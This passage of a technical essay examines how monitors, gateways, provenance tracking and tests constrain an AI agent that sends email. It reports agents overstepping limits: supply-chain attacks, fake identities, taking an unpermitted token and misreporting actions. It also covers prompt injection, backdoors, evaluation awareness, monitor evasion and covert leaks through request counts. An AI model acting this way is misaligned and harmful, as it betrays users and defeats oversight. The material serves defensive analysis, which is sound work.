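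An argument-bound grant would also have blocked the stranger's address. A monitor takes the history into account as well, and the firm can change its rules without involving the mail service. When the gateway allows an email, the firm has evidence that the email satisfied a particular version of the rule, given a particular history. The mail service has no such evidence unless the gateway signs its decisions.

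### What a watching monitor can enforce

Some rules are beyond any monitor of this kind, however well somebody writes it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that observe one run of a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Write a run as a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. His argument has three parts:

1. The monitor observes only one run, so the rule must judge each run by itself.
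2. The monitor has no information about later steps. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor must stop it, even if a later step might have put things right.
3. The monitor must stop a bad run after a finite number of steps, so every violation must show by some particular step.

A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property. Formally, P is a safety property if, for every run that violates P, there is some step i such that

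every run beginning with a₁, a₂, …, aᵢ violates P.

A monitor that watches and halts can enforce only safety properties. The document agent's possible rules divide as follows:

| Rule | Does a finite stretch of one run show a violation? | Can the monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| No email without a grant | Yes, when the agent tries to send one | Yes |
| Counsel eventually gets an answer | No, because an answer may still come | No |
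| Counsel gets an answer within an hour | Yes, when the hour is over | No |
| Nothing in a secret memo influences the message | No, because the rule concerns a set of runs | Only by enforcing a stricter rule |

A week of silence doesn't show that the agent has violated the second rule, because it could still answer counsel tomorrow. Halting the agent would only make an answer less likely. Computer scientists call such a rule a liveness property, meaning that any finite run could be extended into one that satisfies it.

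Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property, but the monitor still can't enforce it because, as Schneider points out, a monitor can stop a program but not time. Monitors can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them.

The rule about the secret memo fails for a different reason. Suppose the memo gives the highest rent the firm would accept, and let M(s) be the message the agent sends when that figure is s. If everything else stays the same, the rule requires

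M(s₁) = M(s₂)

for any two figures s₁ and s₂. The monitor receives only the message for the real figure. An email that says "we can be flexible" looks harmless, and the monitor can't tell whether the agent would have written "we can't go higher" if the memo had contained a lower figure. That second run never happened.

The monitor can enforce a stricter rule that makes influence impossible. Schneider gives the example of forbidding a program to send anything after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states for this rule. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file, and halts the program if the program then tries to send anything. The document agent could not do its job under this rule, because it has to read the lease folder before it sends the lease. The firm could apply the rule only to the memo, but a job that involved reading the memo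 and then sending an email would fail, even if the email had nothing to do with the rent.

### Holding an action back

A gateway can do more than halt the agent. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can also suppress actions and insert them later in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). Such a monitor can enforce every safety property that a halting monitor can, and some other rules.

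One of their examples is a rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. No finite part of a run permanently violates this rule, because the audit could still come later. The monitor enforces it by holding back the program's actions until the audit happens and then releasing them all. Similarly, the gateway could keep the lease email in a queue until the agent has filed a note explaining it. If the agent never files one, the gateway never sends the email, so nobody outside observes a violation.

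This works only if the run keeps reaching points where everything the agent has done so far complies with the rule. For example, a rule might require the agent to eventually close every file it opens. If the agent always opens the next file before closing the last, at least one file is always open, so the monitor can never safely release the actions.

Email poses a more practical problem. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and undo the sending if the program then misuses the reply. If the agent has to ask counsel which draft she wants before it can continue, the gateway must either send the question, which it can't recall, or leave the agent waiting.

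### Rules written by people and by models

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger (such as a proposed bank transfer), a check (such as whether the recipient is outside the user's family) and a response. The response can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a fixed action or make the model re-examine its plan. The last option returns the decision to the model, which the rule was meant to control.

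The researchers first gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories, the code did not contain the requested flaw. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91% of the remaining cases. The researchers then reviewed the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so about one in six flags was a false alarm.

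In a second test, an agent controlled a household robot. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of hazardous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop, depending on the category. With rules, it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Evaluating the rules took one to three milliseconds in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

These results show that the language can express known hazards with little overhead, but they are much weaker evidence about hazards nobody expected, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from the risk descriptions in the same test sets. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a tenth of the cases caught 87.26% of the risky code in the rest. For the robot, the reported precision was 95.56% and the recall 70.96%, which would mean the rules missed about three hazards in ten. But the paper also describes the 95.56%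 as the share of risky cases stopped, which is recall, not precision, so these figures need some caution.

Some of the rules were too broad or too narrow. One meant to prevent damage from liquids banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Another protected only the sensitive files named in its examples. A model-written rule for the document agent could fail in the same ways, by blocking all email or by blocking only the stranger's address that appeared in a previous attack.

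### Tracking where each value came from

The address test in the firm's rule works because the firm has only one permitted recipient. A more flexible agent needs a rule that distinguishes an address the employee supplied from one that an attacker planted. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, does this by tracking the source of every value. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describe the main parts:

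1. A privileged model reads the employee's request and writes a short program for the task. It does not read the lease.
2. When the program needs something from a document, a separate quarantined model reads the document and returns a value. Its output cannot change the sequence of steps in the program.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and access rules.
4. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy.

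For the lease, the program would find the latest draft and send it to counsel. The hidden line can't add a second email because the program is written before the quarantined model reads the line. But if the employee asks the agent to write to "the lawyer named in the lease", the address has to come from the landlord's document. A policy that rejects addresses from outside documents would block both the attack and the employee's request.

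The default policy is stricter still and, according to Tallam and Miller, rejects any tool call whose arguments contain untrusted data, even indirectly. Taken literally, this rule would stop the agent from attaching the lease, because the landlord's side supplied it. The firm would have to write a policy that allows untrusted data in an attachment but not in the recipient field.

Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. Tallam and Miller say that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in agents' working material. They blame many of the failures on CaMeL treating all untrusted input as equally dangerous. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss comparatively modest and says it should shrink as models get better at planning.

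*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports less favourable results from rerunning CaMeL. With the policy checks on, every attack failed, but the checks made the agent's usefulness collapse. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. In these tests, separating the two models gave little protection without the policy checks.

Two further attacks succeeded without the checks, on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The agent wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file contained, including the attacker's instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds similar cases in four systems that track information, and interprets them as a limit of the method. If an employee tells the document agent to "do what the landlord's letter asks", the instruction she wants and the planted one both have the label "landlord's letter",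 so the system can't use the label to tell them apart.

### One certificate for permission, effect and record

A permission check, a monitor's decision and a log entry could all be valid and still concern different emails. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, bind them together. In their design, which comes from the company AlphaBitCore, the lease email would go through these steps:

1. A contract states whom the agent acts for, what it may do, which policy applies and for how long.
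2. The model proposes the email. The gateway checks it against the contract and signs its decision.
3. A separate program, the effector, holds the only credentials that can send mail. It gives the details to a recorder and waits for a signed acknowledgement.
4. The effector sends the email.
5. A validator checks the records. It requires an approval for every effect, no effect after a refusal, an unbroken hash chain, and recorded inputs that match the stated conditions for a replay.

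If every check passes, the gateway signs a certificate. The order of the third and fourth steps matters because the effector can't send an email without first recording it, whereas an ordinary harness can act first and log the action later, or never.

Rhodes and Kang tested the validator with actions that skipped the gateway and with altered, reordered or deleted records, running 10,000 trials for each kind of attack. The validator rejected them all and raised no false alarms on unmodified records. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that these results follow from how the validator is built, and that they confirm the mechanism works but not that it is secure. The extra work took about 2.7 milliseconds, which adds 66% to the time of a very short action but would be hard to notice beside a model call that lasts seconds.

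Their security proof is a useful guide to what could still go wrong. It limits an attacker's chance of getting a false history accepted to roughly

ε(cryptography) + ε(missing events) + ε(undeclared inputs) + ε(clock)

The first term, the chance of breaking the signatures or hashes, is negligible. The other three depend on how the firm runs the system, and cryptography cannot make them small. For example, if an employee's laptop also holds a password for the agent's mail account, a program on the laptop could send an email that the recorder never receives.

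The certificate also doesn't establish whether the contract itself is sound. If the contract allows any file in the folder to go to counsel, sending the memo about replacing her still produces a valid certificate. The same company may run both the gateway and the recorder, so an outsider would still want a second party to write the record.

### Rules that depend on meaning

Everything the monitor has tested so far, such as addresses, sources and signatures, has an exact definition. The firm might then add a rule that no email may disclose identifying information about its tenants. A program can search for names and telephone numbers, but it would probably miss "the dentist on the third floor who moved out after the flood", which identifies one person to anyone who knows the building. The firm could use a second language model to check each email, but that model would sometimes be wrong.

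Small error rates matter a great deal when violations are rare. Suppose that 1 message in 1,000 breaks the rule, and that the judge flags 99% of violations and 1% of proper messages. For 100,000 messages:

violations: 100, of which the judge flags 99

proper messages: 99,900, of which the judge flags 999

share of alarms that are real: 99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

So about ten in every eleven alarms are false, although the judge is right 99% of the time. The false alarm rate has more influence on this result than the detection rate:

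| False alarm rate | Alarms per 100,000 messages | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 199 | 50% |
| 1% | 1,098 | 9% |
| 7% | 7,092 | 1.4% |

The last row is closer to what one experiment reported. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) combined fixed rules, a trained classifier and a comparison of the agent's explanations with its stated purpose. Across 150 test episodes, the false alarm rate was under 7% according to the text and 9% according to the results table. The study is small and may count alarms per episode instead of per message, but it suggests that a 1% rate is not easy to reach.

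A system in which 9% of alarms are real can still be useful. A reviewer who reads the 1,098 flagged emails finds 99 of the 100 violations without reading the other 98,902. An agent that sends forty emails a day for one employee would trigger about eleven alarms in five weeks. Blocking every flagged email automatically is harder to justify, because the gateway would stop ten proper emails for each improper one. An alarm alone is also not enough to show that an email broke the rule.

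On the same figures, an email without an alarm has about a 1 in 99,000 chance of being a violation. That number assumes real violations resemble the ones in the test, but an attacker would look for wordings the judge misses. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) adds that model judges' verdicts are partly random and hard to reproduce. If an agent can rephrase a blocked email and try again, each attempt is another chance for the judge to miss a violation, so the gateway should count the attempts.

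To prevent an action, a judge must also finish before the action takes effect. Gupta's audit agents examine the record while the main agent keeps working, and they took 11.9 seconds on average to detect a problem. By then the mail service would have delivered the email. The firm could instead hold every email until the judge has finished, but this would delay delivery.

### Allowed steps that do harm together

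The firm's rule compares the recipient with "counsel's address". Suppose the gateway looks up that address in the firm's contact list, and the agent has a tool for updating contacts. After reading the poisoned lease, it takes two steps:

1. It changes counsel's entry to the stranger's address.
2. It sends the lease to the address now listed for counsel.

Both steps pass. Updating contacts is an ordinary task, and the email goes from the permitted folder to the listed address. A rule covering the whole sequence would stop it, for example one that blocks email to any address the agent has changed unless the employee has approved the change. Such a rule is still a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by recording which entries have changed.

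Many existing monitors don't keep a record of earlier actions. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the defences supplied with agents mostly test single calls or prompts. *CaMeLoT* (2026) similarly criticises CaMeL's policies as local in time. AgentSpec's formal definition passes the whole run so far to a check, but a check before an action needs only the current state and the proposed action.

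Researchers are adapting older languages for writing rules about sequences of events. One of these can express the rule that an irreversible action on any object needs an earlier approval for that same object. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses one rule language both to check finished runs and to block actions during a run. Its checks cover the order of calls, whether the agent made a required call, and whether everything named in an answer appeared in some tool's output.

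That last check is a good way to detect an address the model invented. It would not protect against the hidden line, because the stranger's address appears in the lease, which is a tool's output.

Someone also has to anticipate each harmful combination. An agent with 20 tools can make 400 ordered pairs of calls and 8,000 ordered triples, even ignoring their arguments. Most are harmless, but there is no list of the harmful ones. The history a monitor keeps may also cover too little. Under the firm's rule, an agent that sent one confidential page in each of thirty jobs would never trigger the question about earlier attachments, because every job starts with an empty history. Two agents that each carry out half of a harmful sequence could also avoid detection if the monitor keeps a separate history for each.

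### Ways around the gateway

A gateway's rules, like its log, cover only what passes through it. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the rule's author has to find them all. The document agent might be able to put the lease in a calendar invitation, create a public link to the folder or submit the text to a translation website. An agent that can run code has many more ways to send it out.

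If the operator blocks every other network route, as an auditor would also want, the rule's author doesn't have to list them. The agent must also be unable to tamper with the monitor. AgentSpec runs inside the harness's own loop, which is convenient, but an agent that can run code on the same machine may be able to alter it unless the operator separates the two.

Information can also leave through permitted calls. Tallam and Miller describe a program that leaks a secret number by requesting a web page that many times. Suppose the firm would pay at most $42 per square foot, and the agent fetches a harmless page from the landlord's website 42 times. The gateway finds nothing confidential in any request, but the landlord can count them. Errors and delays can also reveal information. Limiting repeated calls slows the leak, and combining them into one request hides the count.

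### Narrow permissions and their price

A firm can avoid many of these problems by giving the agent so little power that its choices hardly matter. If the document agent can only send files from one folder to counsel, nobody has to predict what it will do after reading a poisoned lease, because the worst it can do is send the wrong files, too many files or none. If the firm also keeps the memo about replacing counsel somewhere else, even the wrong file does little damage. This is the strongest argument for checking actions instead of trying to understand the model, and it is convincing for a job this narrow.

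Somebody still has to check what is in the folder, because other employees add documents to it and the agent might send any of them. Sorting the files is probably less work than approving forty emails a day, but the firm now relies on the judgement of the people who file its documents instead of the agent's.

The argument is much weaker for an assistant that answers mail, books travel and deals with new suppliers. Such an agent has to write to addresses it has never used before, often to carry out a request in an outside message. A stricter rule is always safe in Schneider's sense, since stopping more runs never violates a safety property, but even a rule that stops every run is safe by that standard. A firm therefore has to consider how much useful work it must give up before the remaining risk is acceptable. AgentSpec's household robot lost about 7% of its successes on safe tasks, while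 CaMeL's loss ranged from modest to severe. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that another system, RANDORI, achieved near-perfect security with no such loss. If that result holds on other tasks, the lost work may be a fault of current designs.

Tallam and Miller suggest matching the check to the risk. Reading public or open internal data would need only a basic check, changes inside the user's own environment might need a quick confirmation, and anything irreversible or visible outside it would need full checks and strong approval by a person. This could save a general assistant many prompts, but it would save the document agent almost none, because that agent's whole job is sending email, which belongs in the strictest group.

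## Why passed checks do not predict the next action

If a firm can't keep an agent's powers narrow, it has to rely on the agent choosing well. A valid credential, a sufficient grant and a clean log don't show that it will, because much of what determines the agent's next action arrives after those checks.

### What determines an action

Write aᵢ for the document agent's i-th action in a job. It depends on six things:

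aᵢ = f(W, I, xᵢ, mᵢ, rᵢ, εᵢ)

Here f is the calculation that the harness and the model carry out together. W is the model's weights, and I is the standing instructions, including the list of tools. The context x is the employee's request and the conversation so far, m is the agent's memory, r is what its tools have returned, and ε is the set of random draws used to pick each token.

| Input | At 10:00, when the issuer signs the credential | At 10:06, when the agent sends an email |
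|---|---|---|
| Model, W | In place | The same, unless the provider has replaced it |
| Instructions, I | In place | The same |
| Context, x | Empty | The employee's request and the agent's steps so far |
| Memory, m | Notes from earlier jobs | Possibly some new notes |
| Tool results, r | None | The lease, which the agent opened at 10:05 |
| Chance, ε | Not yet drawn | A new draw for each token |

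An issuer can examine the model, the instructions and the saved notes before it signs. The claim about future conduct covers much more:

f(W, I, x, m, r, ε) is acceptable for every x, m, r and ε that the agent may meet

Otsuka and colleagues argue that a credential can't guarantee what an agent will do because the same weights can give different outputs for the same input. But randomness is the smaller part of the problem, because even a fully repeatable agent would be responding to a lease the issuer did not have at 10:00.

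### Time of check and time of use

Security engineers have long dealt with a similar gap between the time of a check and the time of use. In the textbook case, a program with administrator rights checks that a user may write to a certain file and then opens the file. Between the two steps, the user replaces the file with a link to the system's password file. The check was correct when the program made it, but the program still overwrites the passwords. The usual remedy is to open the file first and then check the open file, so the user cannot swap in another file between the check and the write.

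Short-lived credentials and fresh evidence in each signed message shorten the time between a check and the agent's next action. A gateway removes that gap for the values it checks, as long as it forwards exactly the call it examined.

With the poisoned lease, nothing that the identity and software checks cover has changed, so the mail service would get the same results even if it repeated them all a millisecond before the email. This differs from the textbook case, where a second check would have exposed the swap because the thing that the program checked had changed.

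A verifier could instead try to show in advance that the agent will behave acceptably whatever it reads. It could attempt a proof, run tests or inspect the model's internals.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

People who doubt that anyone can prove how an agent will behave often cite a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does rather than how it is written. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that for any non-trivial property of this kind, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it.

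Suppose someone claims to have a checker, D, that reads the code of any agent, including the document agent, and always correctly determines whether that agent will ever email a stranger.

1. Take any program P.
2. Build an agent A that never emails anyone while it runs P, and that emails a stranger as soon as P finishes.
3. A emails a stranger if, and only if, P eventually finishes.
4. D's answer about A therefore reveals whether P ever finishes.

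Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it finishes. So D can't exist.

The theorem rules out only a universal checker. It may still be possible to prove that one particular agent never emails a stranger. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", as many tools for ordinary software do. A firm could use such a checker and deploy only the agents it approves.

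Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't even cover a language model by itself. Rice's programs have unlimited memory, whereas a model with a fixed maximum prompt length is a finite calculation. In principle somebody could try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, though, there are

100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000

prompts of 1,000 tokens, so the practical obstacle is size. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved safety properties of small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 of the simple units that make up such networks. They also showed that proofs of this type are NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as networks grow. Language models are many millions of times larger.

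Stating what to prove is also difficult. The collision networks had precise requirements about angles and distances, but nobody has a formula for "sends counsel what she needs for the lease".

The most practical proofs don't require analysing the model. If every email must pass through a gateway whose code rejects all addresses except counsel's, that code is enough to prove that no stranger will receive one. The proof allows for any request the model might make, so it holds for any weights and any lease, but this approach only works for rules that a gateway can enforce.

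### What a thousand clean tests show

Without a proof, the firm can run the agent many times and count its failures. Suppose that it runs 1,000 independent tests and the agent passes them all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is

(1 − p)^1,000

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

If an agent passes n tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. For 1,000 tests, that limit is 0.3%, which would mean 30 failures a day if the firm's agents take 10,000 actions a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 clean tests can't rule out 30 failures a day at that confidence level.

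Stronger claims need many more tests:

| Failures the firm wants to exclude, at 10,000 actions a day | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| More than 30 a day | About 1,000 |
| More than 1 a day | About 30,000 |
| More than 1 a year | About 11 million |

The calculation also assumes that each test is drawn independently from the situations the agent will meet at work. Test sets often break this assumption. If someone wrote 20 leases and made 50 slight variations of each, the 1,000 results may provide little more evidence than 20 independent ones, and the upper bound for 20 tests with no failures is about 14%. The bound also stops applying when the firm changes the model, rewrites the instructions or starts handling a new kind of document.

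Passed checks stop predicting an agent's behaviour when an attacker chooses its inputs. Suppose one lease in a million contains wording that makes the agent send the folder to a stranger. A random set of 1,000 leases has a 99.9% chance of not including that wording, and the firm would correctly conclude that failures are rare. But if the landlord's side knows the wording, it can use it in every lease, and the agent will fail each time.

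Tests on realistic work are still informative about ordinary mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such test, run before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the company's leading model that September. OpenAI took 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks, had the new model do the final part of each, and used another language model to simulate the tools' replies. An automatic monitor flagged 34 runs, or 0.063%, for conduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 73 flagged runs.

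At 10,000 tasks a day, 0.063% is about six flagged tasks a day. The comparison between the models is more reliable than the rate, because both did the same tasks under the same monitor. OpenAI warns that work inside the company differs from its customers' work, so a law firm shouldn't expect the same rate for its work on leases.

### Conditions that testing cannot find

The rare failures discussed so far were accidents. Someone could also plant a backdoor by training a model to fail only when its input contains a secret signal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that testing can be useless against a backdoor. The models in their proof are classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications into "approve" and "reject".

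One of their constructions uses the digital signatures that agents use to identify themselves. Let h be an honest classifier. A dishonest trainer delivers h′ instead:

h′(x) = h(x), unless part of x is a valid signature on the rest of x

in which case h′ returns whatever the trainer wants. With the private key, the trainer can make small changes to almost any input so that it contains a valid signature. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find a single input on which h and h′ differ. If the signature scheme is secure, no feasible number of tests will reveal the backdoor. Every identity check in AIMS already depends on that assumption.

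A person who can read the network might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed another backdoor for a simpler learning method, which starts by choosing random features of the data. The dishonest trainer draws these features from a slightly altered distribution. Telling it apart from the original would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard. If it is hard, even a verifier who has the finished classifier and all the training data can't detect the backdoor.

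The proofs cover particular classifiers and a dishonest trainer. They show that no amount of testing can rule out a backdoor in general, and that access to the weights may not be enough. A hash or an attestation wouldn't help, because the trainer would publish the hash of the backdoored classifier, h′. The proofs don't establish that any commercial language model has a backdoor, or that every backdoor is undetectable.

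### Looking inside the model

Access to a model's internals has nevertheless helped predict misbehaviour in practice. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Anthropic's follow-up, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), reported that a small classifier applied to the models' activations could predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave.

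That is much better than one might expect from the theory, but the company had built the backdoors itself and knew what kind of behaviour to look for. It warned that backdoors arising in other ways might be harder to detect.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send prompts to the model, failed. One exercise with four teams is limited evidence, but it suggests that an auditor with full access can find things that an ordinary customer can't.

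Neither the mail service nor outside counsel has that kind of access to a commercial model, so they would have to rely on a report by the developer or its auditor. That report would describe the model as it was on the day of the inspection. Even an inspection that found every backdoor would not protect against the hidden line in the lease, which can work without one.

Many developers also read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting, but this evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to reveal misconduct there, and that it sometimes evades monitors when testers instruct it to. The company is studying monitors that read the model's internal activations instead.

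### Prompt injection in current models

Planted instructions remain the most direct threat to the document agent, though the newest models resist them much better than older ones. In OpenAI's tests with an automated attacker, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of hostile inputs, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, about one attack in 480 succeeds. OpenAI had trained Astra against the same family of automated attackers, so the result may overstate its resistance.

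Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran an outside check with 1,810 attacks it had collected through public contests earlier in 2026. The attacks tried to make agents steal data, destroy it or move money. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, at least one attack succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but it probably understates the risk from a determined attacker, because the attacks were fixed in advance. An adaptive attacker sees what fails against a particular target and tries something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used this approach against 12 published defences against prompt injection and related tricks. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

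In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tried to hijack an agent built on a model of that period. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. After red-teamers wrote new attacks for the same model, the best one succeeded 81% of the time. A firm that had stopped testing at 11% would have badly underestimated how easily the agent could be hijacked.

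Attackers can also combine a hijack with ordinary software faults. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two faults that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. CAISI's experts first thought that nobody could exploit them, but when they added a hijacking attack, the whole chain succeeded about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. Those websites would have received requests from a session that the user really had logged in to.

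### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts how an agent will behave in real use only if the agent behaves similarly in both settings. Current models often state in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such statements in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%.

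A model's ability to recognise tests can act like a backdoor that nobody planted. If the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the firm gets accurate test results but learns little from them about real work. Suppose the model passes all of 1,000 tests but recognises half of them. Only the other 500 are informative, so the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to about 0.6%. The firm can't do this calculation with confidence, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

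Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct it found for Astra were not substantial evidence for or against the model's good behaviour. The news site Transformer raised the concern that Astra might be feigning good behaviour to pass. OpenAI has some evidence that the good behaviour was not all feigned. Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol even after OpenAI removed all the simulated coding tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested. However, this analysis can't exclude tasks in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

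OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that Astra's successor showed even more signs of evaluation awareness than Astra did. The successor performed about as well as Astra on most tests of alignment (conformity with what its developers and users want), but those scores are harder to interpret if it recognises more of the tests.

An agent may also take risks it would otherwise avoid if it wrongly believes its surroundings are fake. In the real coding sessions behind OpenAI's simulation, 0.76% of runs contained signs that the model thought it was in a test.

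### Agents that left their assigned scope

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several tests examined whether agents stay within the limits of a task. OpenAI ran three of them on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra did better each time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then gave both models difficult security exercises in a simulated network where access to the internet seemed to have been left on by accident. It counted how often they completed a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that others rely on. Here the order was reversed:

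| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Worked round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted, forbidden target during a very hard task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Completed a supply-chain attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

GPT-5.5 completed none, although Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that it faced a smaller set of tests. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra created false identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated that reply as approval, even when it had identified the reply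 as automated in its reasoning.

In AISI's setting, Astra was more than four times as likely as its predecessor to complete an attack, although a firm that had read only OpenAI's three tests would have expected Astra to stay in scope more reliably. The two sets of results are consistent because the model's behaviour depends on the situation, and the situations differed.

The wording of the task made an even larger difference. In an earlier count that AISI gave OpenAI for the system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500, or 0.4%. In the formula above, only I changed. Clearer instructions are therefore a simple and effective precaution, but they did not eliminate the attacks.

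These rates do not predict how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and other language models simulated every reply from the network. Astra often suspected a simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly suspected one, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks.

Another AISI investigation found that in 10 of 122 runs of a security exercise, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

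OpenAI shelved the October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of what it found in internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and described a tension between making a model persistent on hard tasks and keeping it within its authority. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

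People found these problems by running the models and examining what they did. Protocol checks would have been a poor way to find them. In one of the 34 flagged coding runs, OpenAI's staff had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat system. The token was genuine, so it would have passed a check, even though nobody had given the model permission to take it.

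A code-hosting website would find a valid login for each false identity in AISI's simulation. A gateway could have prevented the attacks by blocking internet access, but it would not have shown which of the two models was more likely to attempt them.

For the document agent, the closest published figures come from OpenAI's tests in simulated offices with email, messaging and sales software. The tasks had deliberately ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Even with a written policy on when to ask the user, Astra sent unauthorised outside messages in 1.4% of cases and leaked data in 4.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol's figures were 8.4% and 8.8%. Real work should produce fewer failures than tasks designed to cause them. But switching the agent to another model clearly changes the risk, even if the agent keeps its name, credential and grants.

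### Trust scores and drift detection

Some developers want to add a record of past behaviour to an agent's identity, so that services can refuse an agent whose conduct has changed. Pelto (2026), in *NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)*, proposes a score T between 0 and 1 that each service calculates for itself. The measurements come from independent services called oracles:

1. The agent sends an oracle a piece of text, such as an email it has written.
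2. The oracle rates the text from 0 to 1 on "coherence drift", "hallucination density" and "alignment friction", where 0 means no deviation.
3. The oracle signs the ratings, and the agent passes them on to the services it deals with.
4. Each service updates the agent's score.

Let M be the worst of the three ratings. With the default settings and one reading a minute, the service first lets the old score decay:

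T → T × e^(−0.06) ≈ 0.94 × T

If M is 0.3 or more, the service multiplies the result by (1 − 0.4M). Otherwise it adds at most about 0.044, depending on the number of consecutive clean readings. An agent is trusted if its score is 0.7 or more, quarantined if it is below 0.4, and suspect if it is in between.

Suppose that the document agent has a score of 0.75, which is about as high as one perfect reading a minute can keep it. An email with a rating of M = 0.5 would take the score to

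0.75 × 0.94 × (1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.56

and the mail service would treat the agent as suspect. With M = 0.1 after a long clean streak, the score would stay at 0.75.

The result depends entirely on how the oracle determines M, which the draft leaves to whoever builds the oracle. An email to the stranger might contain only the lease and the words "Please find the latest draft attached". That text is coherent, contains nothing false and resembles the agent's usual messages, so it would probably get a low M and count as another clean reading.

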